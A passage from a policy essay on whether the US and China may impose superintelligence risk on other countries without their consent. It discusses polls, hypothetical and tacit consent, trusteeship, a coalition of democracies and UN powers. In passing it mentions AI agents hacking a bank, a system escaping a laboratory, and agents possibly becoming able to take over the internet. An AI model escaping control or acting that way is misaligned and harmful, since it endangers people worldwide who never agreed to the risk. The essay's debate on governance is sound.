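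Two national polls addressed the question more directly. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions. That 64% included both people who would never build it and people who would wait for proof that it was safe. Both sponsors want strict limits, and neither poll described what might happen if a rival built it first. A question that mentioned Chinese dominance would probably get a different answer.

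The institute also organized the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Since people signed because they agreed, the number of signatories is little evidence of what everyone else thinks.

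Still, it is sensible to require both scientific agreement and public support. Without scientific agreement, the public might support taking the risk because it misjudged the danger. And scientists who agreed that the risk was down to 0.1% would have no special authority to accept it for others. A convincing test of public support would at least use representative samples in many countries and mention both misalignment and dominance by a rival in the question.

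### Hypothetical and tacit consent

A state that imposes a risk without asking others can't show that they consented by claiming they would agree if they thought about it properly. Surgeons rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient. That is acceptable because the patient can't answer and almost certainly wants to live, whereas Pakistan and Nigeria could answer and did. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". What people would reasonably agree to is still a good test of whether a policy treats them fairly.

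Even as a test of fairness, hypothetical consent wouldn't support every race. In the earlier illustration, an outsider with little to fear from Chinese dominance would benefit from an American race that added one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, but would lose from one that added five. The most risk an outsider would accept therefore depends on how much they have to fear from Chinese dominance. Hypothetical consent may be the best test available for future generations, who can't be asked.

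Outsiders may have consented through their behaviour, since people all over the world use American and Chinese AI and governments buy it for their ministries. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a man tacitly consents to a government merely by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, even though he could leave only by leaping into the sea. John Simmons later argued that silence can count as consent only if people know that it will count, have a reasonable chance to object, and would not suffer badly for objecting.

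Using a chatbot meets none of these conditions for consent to superintelligence. A nurse in Lagos who uses one to translate a leaflet isn't told that this counts as agreeing to its successors. Stopping would not change the danger to her, whereas Hume's sleeper could at least leave the ship by jumping overboard.

Mottley wants governments to make the terms explicit when they buy AI. At a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November, she agreed that small states should have a "kill switch" to cut off their access to a company's models in an emergency, and that a company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said. Such conditions would give Barbados real control over the systems it uses, but they would not cover a system that escapes from a laboratory in California before anyone has sold it.

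### Democracies as trustees

A more generous version of the American case is that democracies act as trustees for everyone. A trustee decides for people who can't decide for themselves, as a guardian manages a child's money. Anthropic argues along somewhat similar lines that democracies should lead in AI so that authoritarian states don't set the rules.

But a trustee must put the beneficiaries first, answer to them, and not use the position for private gain. Trump's speech promised American leadership, which is not the same as trusteeship. The beneficiaries also have limited trust in the United States. When Pew asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively, 37% in the median country trusted the United States, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. The American lead over China isn't a mandate. Castle Bravo is also an awkward precedent, since the United States was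 formally the trustee of the Marshall Islanders when it carried out the test.

Outsiders also cannot remove a trustee who does badly. In November 2026 Americans elected a new Congress, which could set the first national limit on misalignment risk, but Kenyans and Brazilians had no vote. The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti has defended a modest form of trusteeship, in which governments may favour their own citizens but must consider the foreigners their decisions affect and give them a hearing. This standard is reasonable, and meeting it would require asking those foreigners about the risk.

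### A coalition of democracies

The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June would also share chips among trusted partners and withhold them from adversaries, with the hope that all countries would eventually participate. Ryan, writing for the Toda Institute, a peace research organization, thinks such a group would struggle with verification as well as legitimacy, because it could not see what happens outside its own borders. He points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He also wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central role in setting testing and reporting standards.

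The coalition's supporters can reply that waiting for every state to agree would hand control to the autocracies. Talks among 193 governments take years. Ryan himself recalls that in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of work on biological weapons inspections. China could overtake the democracies during such talks, and Chinese diplomats could prolong them to make sure it did. A universal body would also give votes to the governments whose use of AI the coalition fears.

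This is a strong reply to anyone who says that democracies must do nothing until the whole world agrees, but its strength depends on what they want to do in the meantime. A coalition needs nobody's permission to test its own models, publish its risk estimates or slow down, because these reduce the danger to outsiders. The three states that agreed to stop atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 didn't wait for France and China. Urgency is a much weaker excuse for raising the danger to outsiders without consulting them, since the coalition could hold hearings for non-members in a few months while continuing its own work.

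The coalition also need not be limited to democracies. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, none of them liberal democracies, all signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. In November the Government.nl document *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) described AI's opportunities and risks as "inherently global" and said that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone.

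Ryan's nuclear precedent is less encouraging about fairness than about verification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, at least for now, and forbids them to all its other members. India and Pakistan never joined, and India has always called the treaty discriminatory. Dar and Jaishankar probably had this kind of inequality in mind when Dar warned of gatekeeping and Jaishankar insisted on national models. Almost every country has joined the treaty, so broad membership is not enough to give every country an equal say.

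### What the United Nations can do about it

The UN has several bodies that deal with AI, but none can stop a company from training a model. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI. Neither can inspect a laboratory or impose a rule. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the first Dialogue. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, told him that only a few AI companies and their host governments can slow AI development.

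The General Assembly can pass resolutions on AI, but they are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, though not the United States or China against their will. Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026, can convene summits and warn of the danger, but he cannot make anyone negotiate. At Bridgetown he asked for a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026).

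Outsiders have more influence as customers. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept agreed safety principles before selling in a country's market. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, goes further and wants every country to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Companies could easily do without Barbados's market alone, but those that hope to earn trillions of dollars would find it hard to give up Europe, India and Brazil together. This works only if a company values the lost customers more than winning the race, and a government that sees AI as a matter of national survival might make up the lost sales.

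Giving every state a formal say will take longer. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both AI bodies, told Stokel-Walker that states can't review the bodies' mandates until 2027 or 2028. The next Global Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, within the period in which Amodei thinks AI agents might become able to take over the internet.
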